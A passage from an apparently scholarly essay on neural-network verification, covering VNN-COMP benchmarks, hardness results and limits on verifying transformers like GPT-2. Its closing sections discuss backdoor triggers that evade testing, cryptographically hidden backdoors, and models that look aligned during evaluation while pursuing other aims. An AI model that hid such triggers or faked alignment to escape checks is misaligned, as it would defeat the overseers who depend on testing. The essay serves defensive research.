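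The CIFAR-100 results from the competition suggest an even heavier tail than in the simple model. Vibecheck decided 158 of the 200 instances within the 100-second limit, all but a handful of them in the first 50 seconds, so a slightly longer limit would probably not have helped much.

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) used this pattern in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*. They trained models to predict, while a verifier is running, whether it will finish within the time limit, and stopped the runs that seemed unlikely to finish. This cut the total running time by 64% on average while the number of proofs stayed about the same, but it left the difficult instances undecided.

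A few undecided images may be acceptable when estimating a network's robustness across a test set. But if the goal is to rule out a rare failure, the undecided images matter most, because the failure may be in one of them. Median and average solving times don't measure that risk. Researchers should report the share of undecided instances at several time limits, and report correctly classified images separately.

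### Where the ease comes from

Small input sets can make verification easy even for untrained networks. The competition's TLLVerifyBench consists of 32 randomly generated networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. Each network has only two inputs, and each specification covers the whole square where both lie between −2 and 2. Five tools decided all 32 instances. These networks have a special lattice structure that suits fast algorithms, so they don't represent random networks in general. The size of the permitted change also matters, since Salman and colleagues had far more undecided images at larger radii on the same network.

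An added training objective can also make verification much easier, as the comparisons from 2018 and 2019 show most directly. But one of Kaulen's networks was trained with such an objective, and verification still timed out on a seventh of its images.

The evidence that gradient descent itself makes networks easy to verify is much weaker. None of these comparisons includes solving times for exact verification of a network before and after standard training. The closest evidence comes from Salman and colleagues, who found that relaxations were about as loose on untrained networks as on networks with standard training. This suggests that any benefit is small, so the third premise of the argument from benign training gives little support to the second. Many of the successes come from networks trained to be verifiable, or from specifications with few inputs or tiny changes.

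A direct test would be to save a network's weights at several points during standard training and run the same verifier on each version. An untrained classifier assigns classes almost at random and with tiny margins, so an attack would refute most robustness claims immediately, and the network would look easy to verify. Researchers could avoid this by choosing a separate output threshold for each version, so that the true margin is always the same fraction of the output's range. If the number of cases then fell sharply during training, that would be the first direct evidence that gradient descent makes networks easier to verify.

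## Tests on networks built to be hard to verify

Four benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 use networks that people built, rewrote or trained specially to test verifiers. α,β-CROWN decided 311 of their 312 instances, compared with 93% of all other instances. If only artificial networks were hard to verify, it should have done worse on these four benchmarks than on the rest.

| Benchmark | Origin of the weights | Instances | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
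|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT ReLU | logic formulas | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| Two-level lattice | random generation | 32 | 32 | – |
| ReLUSplitter | training, then rewriting | 120 | 120 | 52 |
| SoundnessBench | training with hidden counterexamples | 60 | 59 | 11 |

Many of these instances require a search, since SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a problem into cases, did much worse. But the results don't show that artificial networks are easy to verify in general. The networks tested are fairly simple, and SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench were designed mainly to catch bugs in verifiers.

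### Networks that encode logic formulas

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark from random 3-SAT formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, much like the networks in the hardness proofs. One output reaches 1 only if every clause is true, and the other is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample is therefore a solution to the formula, and proving that no counterexample exists shows that the formula has no solution.

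Four tools solved all 100 instances: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent. Each had about 100 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN typically took less than one second.

A verifier can't get these proofs from the triangle relaxation alone. If every variable is ½, each literal is also ½, so the three literals of a clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as true. The network is designed to reject this input with a V-shaped function such as |x − ½|, which reaches its maximum only at 0 and 1. But the relaxation also allows every point on the line between the two tips of the V, so it accepts any value of x from 0 to 1. Once the verifier splits on one of the neurons that form the V, that variable has to be 0 or 1, and the verifier works much like a SAT solver.

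SuperSimple nevertheless got credit for 31 proofs and gave wrong answers on 14 of the formulas that have solutions. Rounding may explain both, because the relaxed bound lies exactly on the threshold, where a tiny numerical error can make it look like a proof.

The benchmark is also a weak test of proofs because the solutions are easy to find. Eight tools found a solution to every solvable formula, though three of those eight proved at most one of the other 50 unsolvable. A program that answered "proved" whenever its attack failed could therefore get a perfect score.

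SAT ReLU is weak evidence about larger formulas. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Well below that ratio, nearly all large random formulas have many solutions, and well above it, contradictions are easier to find. SAT ReLU's formulas have one to five clauses per variable, which includes the hardest ratio, but if Manino spread the ratios evenly, only about one formula in eight would lie between 4 and 4.5. The formulas without solutions are probably closer to the hardest ratio, because a random formula with few clauses per variable almost always has a solution unless it is tiny.

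The unsolvable formulas are therefore probably easy because they are small, rather than because of their ratio of clauses to variables. Ordinary SAT solvers solve random formulas with 100 variables in a fraction of a second, even at the hardest ratio. The test formulas near that ratio may be even smaller. Ladner and colleagues list at most 35,000 parameters per network. If that figure counts every weight, a formula with 4.27 clauses per variable could have only about 73 variables.

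A benchmark that stops at 100 variables also gives little evidence of how solving time grows. A better test would keep the ratio of clauses to variables near 4.27 and increase the number of variables until the verifiers failed.

### Random networks that are easy

The two-level lattice networks are untrained and come from TLLVerifyBench, which James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed for the competition. Each network computes a set of random linear functions of two inputs, takes the smallest value within each of several groups of these functions, and outputs the largest of those minima.

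The largest networks have 67 million parameters, but the functions they compute are fairly simple combinations of 64 linear functions. Any two of the linear functions are equal along a single line, so there are at most 2,016 such lines. These lines divide the plane into at most about two million pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. Each network therefore has about 30 times as many parameters as the maximum number of pieces.

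The specifications are also undemanding, since each only requires the output to stay above or below a randomly chosen number, which will often be far from the true maximum or minimum and leave a wide margin. SobolBox, one of the five tools that decided all 32 instances, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. According to its own description, its "proofs" are highly confident guesses that can be wrong. With two inputs and wide margins, good sampling was enough to get every answer right.

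### One function written in two ways

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University wrote ReLUSplitter, a program that makes an existing verification problem harder without changing what the network computes. It turns stable neurons, which a verifier never needs to split, into unstable ones.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a neuron's weighted input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and simply outputs z. But the same value can also be written with two ReLUs:

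z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both of these neurons are unstable. At z = 2 they output 0, but the triangle relaxation allows each to output anything up to 0.5. The verifier previously had the exact value of 2, but now it has a range from 1.5 to 2.5. Splitting into cases restores the exact value, but each neuron rewritten in this way can double the number of cases.

Rewriting a network without changing its function should hardly affect a gradient attack, which uses only the function's values and slopes. The competition results fit this. SuperSimple found all 24 counterexamples in the ReLUSplitter benchmark, but only 28 of the 96 possible proofs. Rewriting did not stop the best tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, from solving all 120 instances.

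The benchmark includes original and rewritten networks, taken from ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers, and Ladner and colleagues don't report results for the two kinds separately. SuperSimple could therefore have produced few proofs partly because some of the originals were already too hard for it.

Judging by the totals, rewriting still seems to have mattered. The benchmark has 20 specifications, 104 networks and 120 instances, which would fit 20 original problems with five rewritten versions each. If that is the structure and the form of the network made no difference, a verifier would prove all six versions of a problem or none, so its number of proofs would be a multiple of six. SuperSimple proved 28 instances, Bright 58 and PyRAT 70, and none of these is a multiple of six. Each tool would then have proved a claim about one version of a network and failed to prove the same claim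 about another version that computes the same function. The time limit was three times as long for the rewritten versions, which may explain some of the differences, but probably not SuperSimple's, since it computes bounds without search.

The difficulty of verification therefore depends on how a function is represented in the weights as well as on what it computes. This is a problem for the argument from benign training, because even if gradient descent always learned simple functions, it might represent them in a form that is hard to verify. The standard training loss can't prevent this, because it depends only on the network's outputs, which are the same for the easy and hard forms of a function. Any bias toward the easier form would have to come from the way gradient descent moves through the possible weights, or from an extra term in the loss.

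A trained network that is hard to verify may have an equivalent that is easy to verify, and engineers could look for it before starting the verifier. A program could easily merge the two neurons in the example above because they receive exactly opposite inputs, but redundancy in a trained network is unlikely to be so exact.

### Hidden counterexamples

In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the ViT benchmark, as ACT did in 2026. Marabou's result turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show why verifiers need tests with known answers.

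Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks to have known counterexamples that attacks would miss. They used gradient-based training to make each network misclassify a few chosen points but resist attacks everywhere else near its data. They trained 26 small networks with between 10 and 75 inputs on random synthetic data, and planted ten counterexamples in each. They kept the 206 counterexamples that much stronger attacks failed to find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each.

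These counterexamples lie in very small regions of the input space. Zhou and colleagues examined two networks more closely and found that the average distance from a counterexample to a correctly classified point was less than 0.001, although the specifications allowed each input to change by up to 0.2 or 0.5. The verifiers also failed to find most of the counterexamples within the time limit of 100 seconds per instance.

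The tests exposed bugs in the verifiers. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proving all nine false specifications when they split on neurons. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which handled one type of layer incorrectly, a bug the developers have since fixed. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence that a result is correct when they share code.

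Half of the specifications had no planted counterexample, and many of these were hard too. When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 45% of them on networks with one convolutional layer, 32.5% on those with two, and 17.5% on those with three. Some of the unproved specifications may be false, since the attacks could also have missed counterexamples that nobody planted. But these networks are tiny, and Zhou and colleagues write that their training method makes the difficulties for verifiers more pronounced.

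The version of SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition has two networks and 60 specifications, at least 45 of them false. These were the results:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's standard gradient attack found no counterexamples, but other tools found many, so whether a counterexample is hidden depends on the search method. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may have helped them prepare. Vibecheck's developers didn't have that advantage, and their tool still found 39 counterexamples.

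In most of the competition, refutations are quick and proofs take longer. Here α,β-CROWN typically took less than a second to prove a specification, but it took at least 20 seconds to refute one, and 113 seconds in one case. SuperSimple completed 11 of the 14 proofs without splitting, so the true specifications are mostly easy to prove. The 2026 version is therefore a good test of how well tools search for rare failures, but a poor test of whether they can finish difficult proofs.

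The wrong answers are harder to interpret because Ladner and colleagues count false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT's eight errors were all on specifications that another tool correctly refuted, so they could be of either kind. α,β-CROWN's error was on the one specification that no tool decided. It was more likely an invalid counterexample, because the organisers normally detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

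SoundnessBench bears on premise 2 of the argument from benign training, that gradient training does not produce hard networks. Zhou and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks that pass strong attacks despite containing known failures, and a complete verifier often reached no answer on them within 100 seconds. So gradient descent itself does not guarantee benign structure.

Nobody trains an ordinary classifier to misclassify particular points and hide the errors. The 2024 networks also had to memorise random labels for random inputs, so they had no natural pattern to learn. Premise 2 could still be true for ordinary objectives and natural data, but its defenders would have to specify which objectives and data they mean and show that the model in question was trained that way. This is difficult to show if the worry is that the model has learned a trigger nobody intended.

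## Why results on small vision networks do not carry over to language models

Most of the networks discussed so far classify small images or control simple systems. A hidden trigger would matter more in a language model. Such a model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. GPT-2 small, which several of the studies below use, is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

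A complete verifier for a language model runs into difficulties with the inputs, the specification, the operations inside the network and the way the model generates text. Enough computing power would overcome some of these difficulties, but others would remain even on an infinitely fast computer.

### Inputs

In a typical image specification, every pixel may become slightly brighter or darker, so the allowed inputs form a small box around one image. But the smallest change to a prompt replaces, adds or removes a whole token.

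With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of length 20. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can run the model but not look inside it would have to try all of them in the worst case.

Claims about all sequences of twenty tokens are hard to prove because the sequences can differ so much from one another, and not only because there are so many of them. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images, yet verifiers often prove claims about sets like this. This works because the images are so close together that most neurons behave the same way on all of them, so one bound covers the whole set.

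Researchers therefore try to recreate the box one step later, after the model has turned each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. In GPT-2 small, an embedding has 768 entries. These numbers can vary continuously, so a verifier can take a small ball around a prompt's embeddings and prove a property of every point in it.

However, only 50,257 points in this 768-dimensional space are token embeddings, and they are far apart compared with the radii that verifiers can handle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token replacement. A proof for a ball of that size therefore covers only one prompt that a user could type, and running the model once would check that prompt.

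In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) build sets that do contain other prompts. For each token, they form the smallest convex set containing the embeddings of its synonyms. If ten words have five variants each, the combined set contains almost ten million sentences. It also contains mixtures, such as the point halfway between the embeddings of "big" and "large", so a verifier may return a counterexample that isn't a sentence.

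An exact verifier could exclude the mixtures by adding a 0-or-1 variable for each candidate token, as mixed integer solvers do for unstable neurons. Exact verification over discrete inputs is therefore possible in principle, but the number of inputs is a severe obstacle. If only one token of a prompt is free, running the model on all 50,257 possibilities gives an exact answer. A trigger could be as long as a sentence, but two free tokens already require 2.5 billion runs, and three require more than 10¹⁴.

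### Specifications

For an image classifier, the output condition is that the right class must score higher than all the others. "The model never deceives its user" is not a condition on scores. Whether a sentence deceives someone depends on what it means, what is true and what the reader already believes, and the output contains none of this. More computing power would not provide the formula for deception that a verifier needs.

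In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and sees a substantial gap between each and the next. Some researchers propose to prove a model safe relative to a specification and a mathematical model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody would still have to show that the world model is accurate. One such proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, but nobody knows enough biology to write that specification.

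A second network could judge the first one's output. The specification would then be a formula requiring the judge's score to stay above a threshold. The cGAN benchmark in VNN-COMP already takes this approach. One network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires the two distances to agree. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN decided 20 of the 21 instances. But a proof shows only that the estimated distance agrees with the requested one, and the image might not look like a vehicle. Similarly, a language model could deceive in ways that a judge of deception doesn't recognise, and still get a good score.

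Even local robustness is less useful for text, because changing one word can rightly change the answer, while a tiny change to an image's pixels should not. Ladner and Althoff report that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's most likely next token in 21% of cases. They treat this as fragility, although in some cases the new token may have been just as good.

Narrower conditions are easier to write down. For example, a specification could require that the first token of a forbidden command never gets the highest score. This condition is precise, but it is far weaker than "never deceives".

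### Attention, softmax and normalization

A ReLU network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but a transformer also multiplies variable quantities by each other, in a step called attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To set how much one token draws on another, it multiplies each entry of the first token's query by the matching entry of the second token's key and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the first token receives the weighted average of the values. For a prompt of 20 tokens, GPT-2 small multiplies about 1.9 million pairs of query and key entries.

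Both factors in each product depend on the prompt, so a verifier has to enclose the saddle-shaped surface q·k between planes. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine two planes on each side. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the upper planes are

q·k ≤ 1 + q − k and q·k ≤ 1 − q + k.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The first plane gives a bound of 3 there, while the second gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1 it is the other way round. The earlier method that Liu and colleagues improve on always uses the same plane. They use both, and represent the lower of the two with a ReLU, which is possible because

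min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

This lets them apply the known relaxations for ReLUs, including slopes tuned by gradient methods as in α-CROWN.

At q = k = 0, however, both planes equal 1 although the product is 0. In general, the error at the centre is a quarter of the product of the widths of the two ranges. If both ranges are 0.02 wide, the error is 0.0001, and making both 100 times wider makes it 10,000 times larger. This helps to explain why verifiers succeed at tiny radii and fail at slightly larger ones.

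Depth makes this worse, because each layer's errors widen the ranges that enter the next. If every layer tripled the widths, 12 layers would multiply them by more than 500,000.

Softmax causes a different loss of precision. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three attention weights, the first between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. A verifier that treats these ranges separately can't rule out that the first two weights are both 0.5, so it can't prove that the first is the largest. But the weights sum to 1 and the third is at least 0.2, so if the first is 0.5, the second is at most 0.3. Zhang and colleagues keep the constraint that the weights sum to 1 throughout their computation.

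Transformers also normalize each token's list of numbers by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the verifier can't rule out a standard deviation close to zero, the bounds after the division become very loose. No entry in a normalized list of 768 numbers can exceed √767, or about 27.7, which limits how loose the bounds can get. But typical entries are around 1, so this limit is rarely enough on its own to prove anything.

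Branch and bound always finishes on a ReLU network, because a finite number of splits makes the network linear on each piece. No finite number of splits does this for a product or an exponential function, so on a network that contains these operations, the verifier may keep splitting forever if the margin is zero.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* makes a similar point about networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. Whether any algorithm can always verify such networks exactly depends on contested mathematical hypotheses, so the problem is usually relaxed to allow a small tolerance δ. The verifier must flag the network if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and must pass it if no output comes within 2δ. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. With this tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for networks of width six with any of the common smooth activation functions,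 including GELU, which GPT-2 uses.

That theorem doesn't cover attention, but the same distinction seems to apply. Verifying a language model exactly may be a different kind of problem from verifying a small vision network, while verifying it to within a small tolerance is the same problem at a larger scale.

### Generating text

A language model writes an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the text and running again on the longer text, so a 100-token answer takes 100 runs. To verify the whole answer, a verifier would have to analyse 100 linked copies of the model, or 1,200 layers for GPT-2 small.

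*Iterated Narrow Networks* (November 2026) shows how complexity can rise with the number of steps. It studies a ReLU network N with four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons per layer, which runs repeatedly on its own output:

xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ).

The question is whether some starting point in a given box ever leads to a forbidden box. The difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

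- If the instance spells out the limit in unary, with one mark per step, the problem is NP-complete.
- If it gives the limit as a binary number, the problem is NEXP-complete. A million needs only 20 binary digits, so a short instance can ask about an enormous number of steps.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

NEXP is like NP, except that certificates can be exponentially long and checking them can take exponential time. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method solves a NEXP-complete problem, but they can only assume the same for NP-complete problems.

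The proof makes the network imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network stores a tape of 0s and 1s as a single number in base 4, writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, or about 0.484 in decimal. If the first symbol is 0, the number is at most 0.5, and if it is 1, the number is at least 0.83. Because of the gap between these ranges, a few ReLUs can read the first symbol.

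Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain other digits and so don't represent a tape, but a specification that allows a whole box of starting points includes them. The network therefore uses its fourth value as a flag that turns on permanently once the simulation reads an invalid digit. Deciding whether the network ever reaches the forbidden box is then equivalent to deciding whether a program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

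The undecidability result does not apply directly to a real language model, because the network in the proof stores unlimited information in exact numbers. A real model reads a limited amount of text and rounds its numbers. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different full-length contexts. A verifier could in principle try them all, so the obstacle that generation creates for a real model is the number of contexts. Like the other hardness results, this one concerns the worst case and doesn't show that training produces networks like the one in the proof.

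A verifier could avoid the chain of copies by proving a condition on a single step for every possible context. If a forbidden token never gets the highest score in any context, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token will never write it. But the proof must then cover all 10⁴⁸¹⁴ contexts, so the set of inputs is again the source of the difficulty.

### What verifiers have achieved on transformers

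A sound method proves only true statements, but it can still be incomplete. The table lists results on transformers and on one small classifier that takes a transformer's output as input.

| Source | Model | Allowed inputs | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues, ViT | image transformers, 68,000–76,000 parameters | pixel changes up to 1/255 | α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 | sound, may not finish |
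| Ladner and colleagues, safeNLP | sentence classifiers, 4,000 parameters | boxes in 30 dimensions | α,β-CROWN proved 418 and refuted 662 of 1,080 | sound and complete |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 small text classifiers | balls around the embeddings of chosen words | tighter bounds on most of 1,400 tasks | sound, incomplete |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 and 355 million parameters | balls of radius 0.0005–0.002 | 41% of cases on the larger model | first layer sound, deeper layers rest on an estimate; incomplete |
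| Ladner and Althoff | single layers of GPT-2 | sets built from synonyms | proven limits on the error of approximate copies | sound for each layer's set, incomplete |
| Agarwal and colleagues | one-layer text generator | all texts | a test of whether two models are similar | statistical |

The competition's ViT benchmark is the best test of current complete verifiers on transformers. Its proposers kept the networks small and replaced the usual normalization with batch normalization, which is a fixed linear step after training. α,β-CROWN still proved only 123 of the 200 instances (61.5%) within the 100-second limit per instance. ACT claimed proofs for all 200, but the competition accepts such claims unless another tool finds a counterexample, so 123 is the safer figure.

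On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the same tool proved 76% of the instances for which it found no counterexample, although those networks are at least 30 times as large as the ViT networks. This suggests that attention makes verification harder at a given size, but does not establish it, because the two benchmarks also differ in training and data. GPT-2 small has more than 1,600 times as many parameters as either ViT network.

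The safeNLP benchmark uses text, but the verifier analyses only a small network with 128 hidden neurons, not a language model. A language model called Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into numbers, and the small network then sorts it into one of two classes. The sentences come from two data sets, one about users who ask a chatbot whether it is human and one about medical questions.

For each sentence, the allowed inputs form the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a collection of paraphrases. In 30 dimensions, even a box around two paraphrases has about a billion corners, and the paraphrases occupy only two of them. A counterexample may therefore not correspond to any sentence, which makes the 662 refutations hard to interpret. The 418 proofs may not cover a new paraphrase, because its embedding might fall outside the box.

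Zhang and colleagues work with a much larger model, but they mostly prove properties of its internal computation rather than its output. One such property is whether a head, which is a part of the attention step, keeps giving the most weight to the same token. They tested this on 60 prompts for two heads in GPT-2's first layer that earlier researchers had found to detect repeated words. At a radius of 0.0005, they proved the property for the first head on all 60 prompts, but for the second on only one. At 0.002, they could not prove it for either head on any prompt.

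These first-layer results are rigorous. For deeper layers, the method approximates all the preceding layers with a linear function and needs a limit on the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this error from samples and multiply the estimate by 2 for GPT-2, or by 1.5 for a smaller model. A search for counterexamples in 450 test cases found none, which is reassuring. But the samples may have missed the largest error, and the multipliers were chosen by experiment, so the results for deeper layers are not proven.

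They also derive a limit that is guaranteed to hold. On a small synthetic transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of that limit, so a fully rigorous version would have to allow for an error at least 75 times larger. Even using the smaller estimate, the method certified only 41.1% of cases on the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, while a strong search found no violation in 90.9% of them. Each case took about 45 minutes.

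Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, often explain a layer by training an approximate copy of it whose features people can read. Ladner and Althoff computed proven upper limits on the difference between GPT-2's layers and their copies when synonyms replace words. For one kind of copy, the limit was below 1 in layer 1 but grew in later layers. The differences that attacks found also grew, so loose limits can't fully explain the growth.

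These proofs do not combine into a proof about GPT-2 as a whole. Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers don't yet scale to the full model, so they run the altered sentences through it and build a separate set around the results at each layer. These sets are not guaranteed to contain everything the earlier layers could produce from the original set of inputs.

Agarwal and colleagues try to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that assigns a weight to every text. Algorithms for checking such automata already exist. But the construction needs a table with one row and one column for every text up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum length of two tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion rows.

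A statistical test then checks whether the model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as the automaton's. The test has a serious weakness for finding triggers: it tolerates a small total difference in probability, so a harmful output with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would not affect the result.

### Compact proofs

All the methods in the table except the last make little use of what the network has learned when computing bounds. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, instead uses an understanding of the network to shorten the proof. According to ARC, the researchers trained a small transformer to find the largest number in a list, then wrote several proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain value.

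The longest proof runs the network on every possible list and gives the exact accuracy, while the shortest shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between use structure in the network, and those that use more of it give better bounds for their length. For lists of four numbers from a range of 64, brute force takes about 17 million runs, whereas a proof whose length grows with the cube of the range would take a constant multiple of about 260,000 steps.

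This supports part of the argument from benign training, because a trained transformer contained structure that made proofs shorter. But people had to find the structure first, and the shorter proofs gave looser bounds. The proofs also concern average accuracy, so a proof that a model is right on at least 99.9% of inputs does not rule out a trigger in the other 0.1%.

ARC still doubts that such proofs will scale, because they must bound even incidental interactions. Its example is an image network in which one neuron detects curves and passes its result to a later curve detector. This connection seems to explain what the later neuron does, but proving it would require showing that no other neuron detects the same curves and cancels the signal.

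ARC considers this an example of how hard it generally is to prove that structure is absent. For example, almost everyone expects a tenth of π's decimal digits to be zeros, but nobody has proved it. ARC therefore looks for explanations in which further structure is presumed absent until someone points it out.

Checking every input to a finite network would require no understanding of it, so ARC's obstacle is still one of size. But ARC's argument suggests that better interpretability would not reduce that size enough. The evidence from small models is consistent with this view but does not settle it. Training might also reduce the incidental interactions. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the approximate copy of one GPT-2 layer for verification, the copy's proven error limit fell by about 90%, but they did not change GPT-2 itself.

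### Restricted components and narrower claims

Verification is more promising when engineers can choose a component that is easy to analyse. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, do this with C-RASP, a small programming language for tasks that transformers can learn. Its programs mainly count symbols and compare the counts. For example, one program checks whether brackets are balanced by counting the opening and closing brackets. It accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point and the totals are equal.

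Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that has mature verification tools. This lets them prove, for instance, that two programs accept the same texts, regardless of length. Their tool took at most 300 seconds per benchmark to find a program from examples and verify it, even though no algorithm can verify every C-RASP program. Here too, the worst case is a poor guide to the difficulty of these particular tasks.

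These programs are easy to verify because of the language they are written in. The tool finds them by trying out small changes, not by gradient descent. According to Jiang and colleagues, the existing translations from transformers to such programs work only for idealized transformers. A proof about the program is therefore not a proof about a trained model that does the same job.

A verified component could also check the inputs or outputs of a model that nobody can verify. The safeNLP proposal suggests using small verified classifiers to screen what users send to a larger system. If a language model can act only by issuing commands from a fixed list, an ordinary program can check each command before carrying it out, and engineers can verify that program without analysing the language model. The specification then concerns commands, which are precisely defined, and it holds for any prompt.

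Such a guard cannot assess the text that the model writes to people or detect whether a permitted command serves a harmful plan. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software and wants verification to be one of several safety methods, but expects learned models to remain better than explicit software at the tasks that suit them best. Those models would still need other safeguards.

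## Whether a deceptive model would be a hard instance

A deceptive model behaves well when it expects to be checked and pursues other aims otherwise. To certify that a model isn't deceptive, a verifier has to prove that no allowed input triggers the bad behaviour. Gradients may not help an attack find such an input, and the verifier would then have to search slowly through cases.

Nobody can yet express "deceptive" as a condition on a language model's outputs. Even with such a condition, the difficulty of verification would depend on the exact claim. Wurm studies the standard planted trigger for image classifiers, a small patch of fixed pixel values that forces one class whatever else the picture shows, and asks whether *some* patch has this effect on *every* picture. Wurm proved that if each pixel of the patch can take only finitely many values, this problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class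 one level above NP and coNP. Unless these levels are equal, which few theorists expect, no polynomial number of calls to an ordinary verifier can solve it.

The claim that no input causes bad behaviour is simpler and stays in coNP. An auditor of an image classifier can't use it, because every practical classifier gets some pictures wrong, with or without a patch. But when an output is never acceptable, a developer wants the simpler claim. In this respect, certifying a deceptive model is no harder than certifying robustness.

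### Where a trigger can come from

Training may accidentally give a model a trigger for bad behaviour. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano describes how developers build tests that penalise bad behaviour and then train on them. This may produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder to avoid the penalty. Its trigger is then any sign that it won't be penalised. Nobody chose this trigger, and gradient descent must have found it gradually, from examples in which acting on it earned reward.

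A person may also plant a trigger by adding examples to the training data or by editing the weights. That person knows the trigger and can make it as rare or strange as the method allows.

Finally, a model may influence its own training. If it has its own aims and recognises that it is in training, it can produce whatever outputs earn reward, leaving gradient descent no error to correct. Christiano argues that training might even reinforce a drift towards ambitious long-term aims, because a model that wants wide deployment will make itself look aligned in every evaluation. Here the trigger is a conclusion the model reaches, which may never have appeared in the training data in any fixed form.

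### Triggers that nobody can produce

Some conditions are easy to recognise but practically impossible to satisfy. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover two well-chosen primes of that size from their product. A model that misbehaved only when a prompt contained the two prime factors of such a number would pass practically any test written by someone who didn't know those factors.

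A complete verifier wouldn't help. Because a counterexample exists, the verifier would have to return it, which would mean factoring the number. SAT solvers have the same difficulty with factoring formulas. Cryptographic results such as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) show that a network can contain a trigger that its maker can use but nobody else can efficiently produce, even with a full description of the network.

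So hard instances of this kind exist, but they suit only the origin in which someone knows the factors. If nobody can produce the factors, nobody will type them into the deployed model, and the behaviour will never appear. A trigger that arises without anyone who knows them has to be an input that occurs in deployment but not in testing.

### What gradient descent fails to learn

The argument from benign training is strong for triggers that arise by accident. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it needs nearly right rules to score better than random ones. Parity functions don't meet this condition. A parity function has a secret subset of the input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that had found 49 of 50 secret bits would do no better than guessing, and the gradient would contain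 almost no information about the missing bit.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tested a rule of this type on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers, using 16 secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

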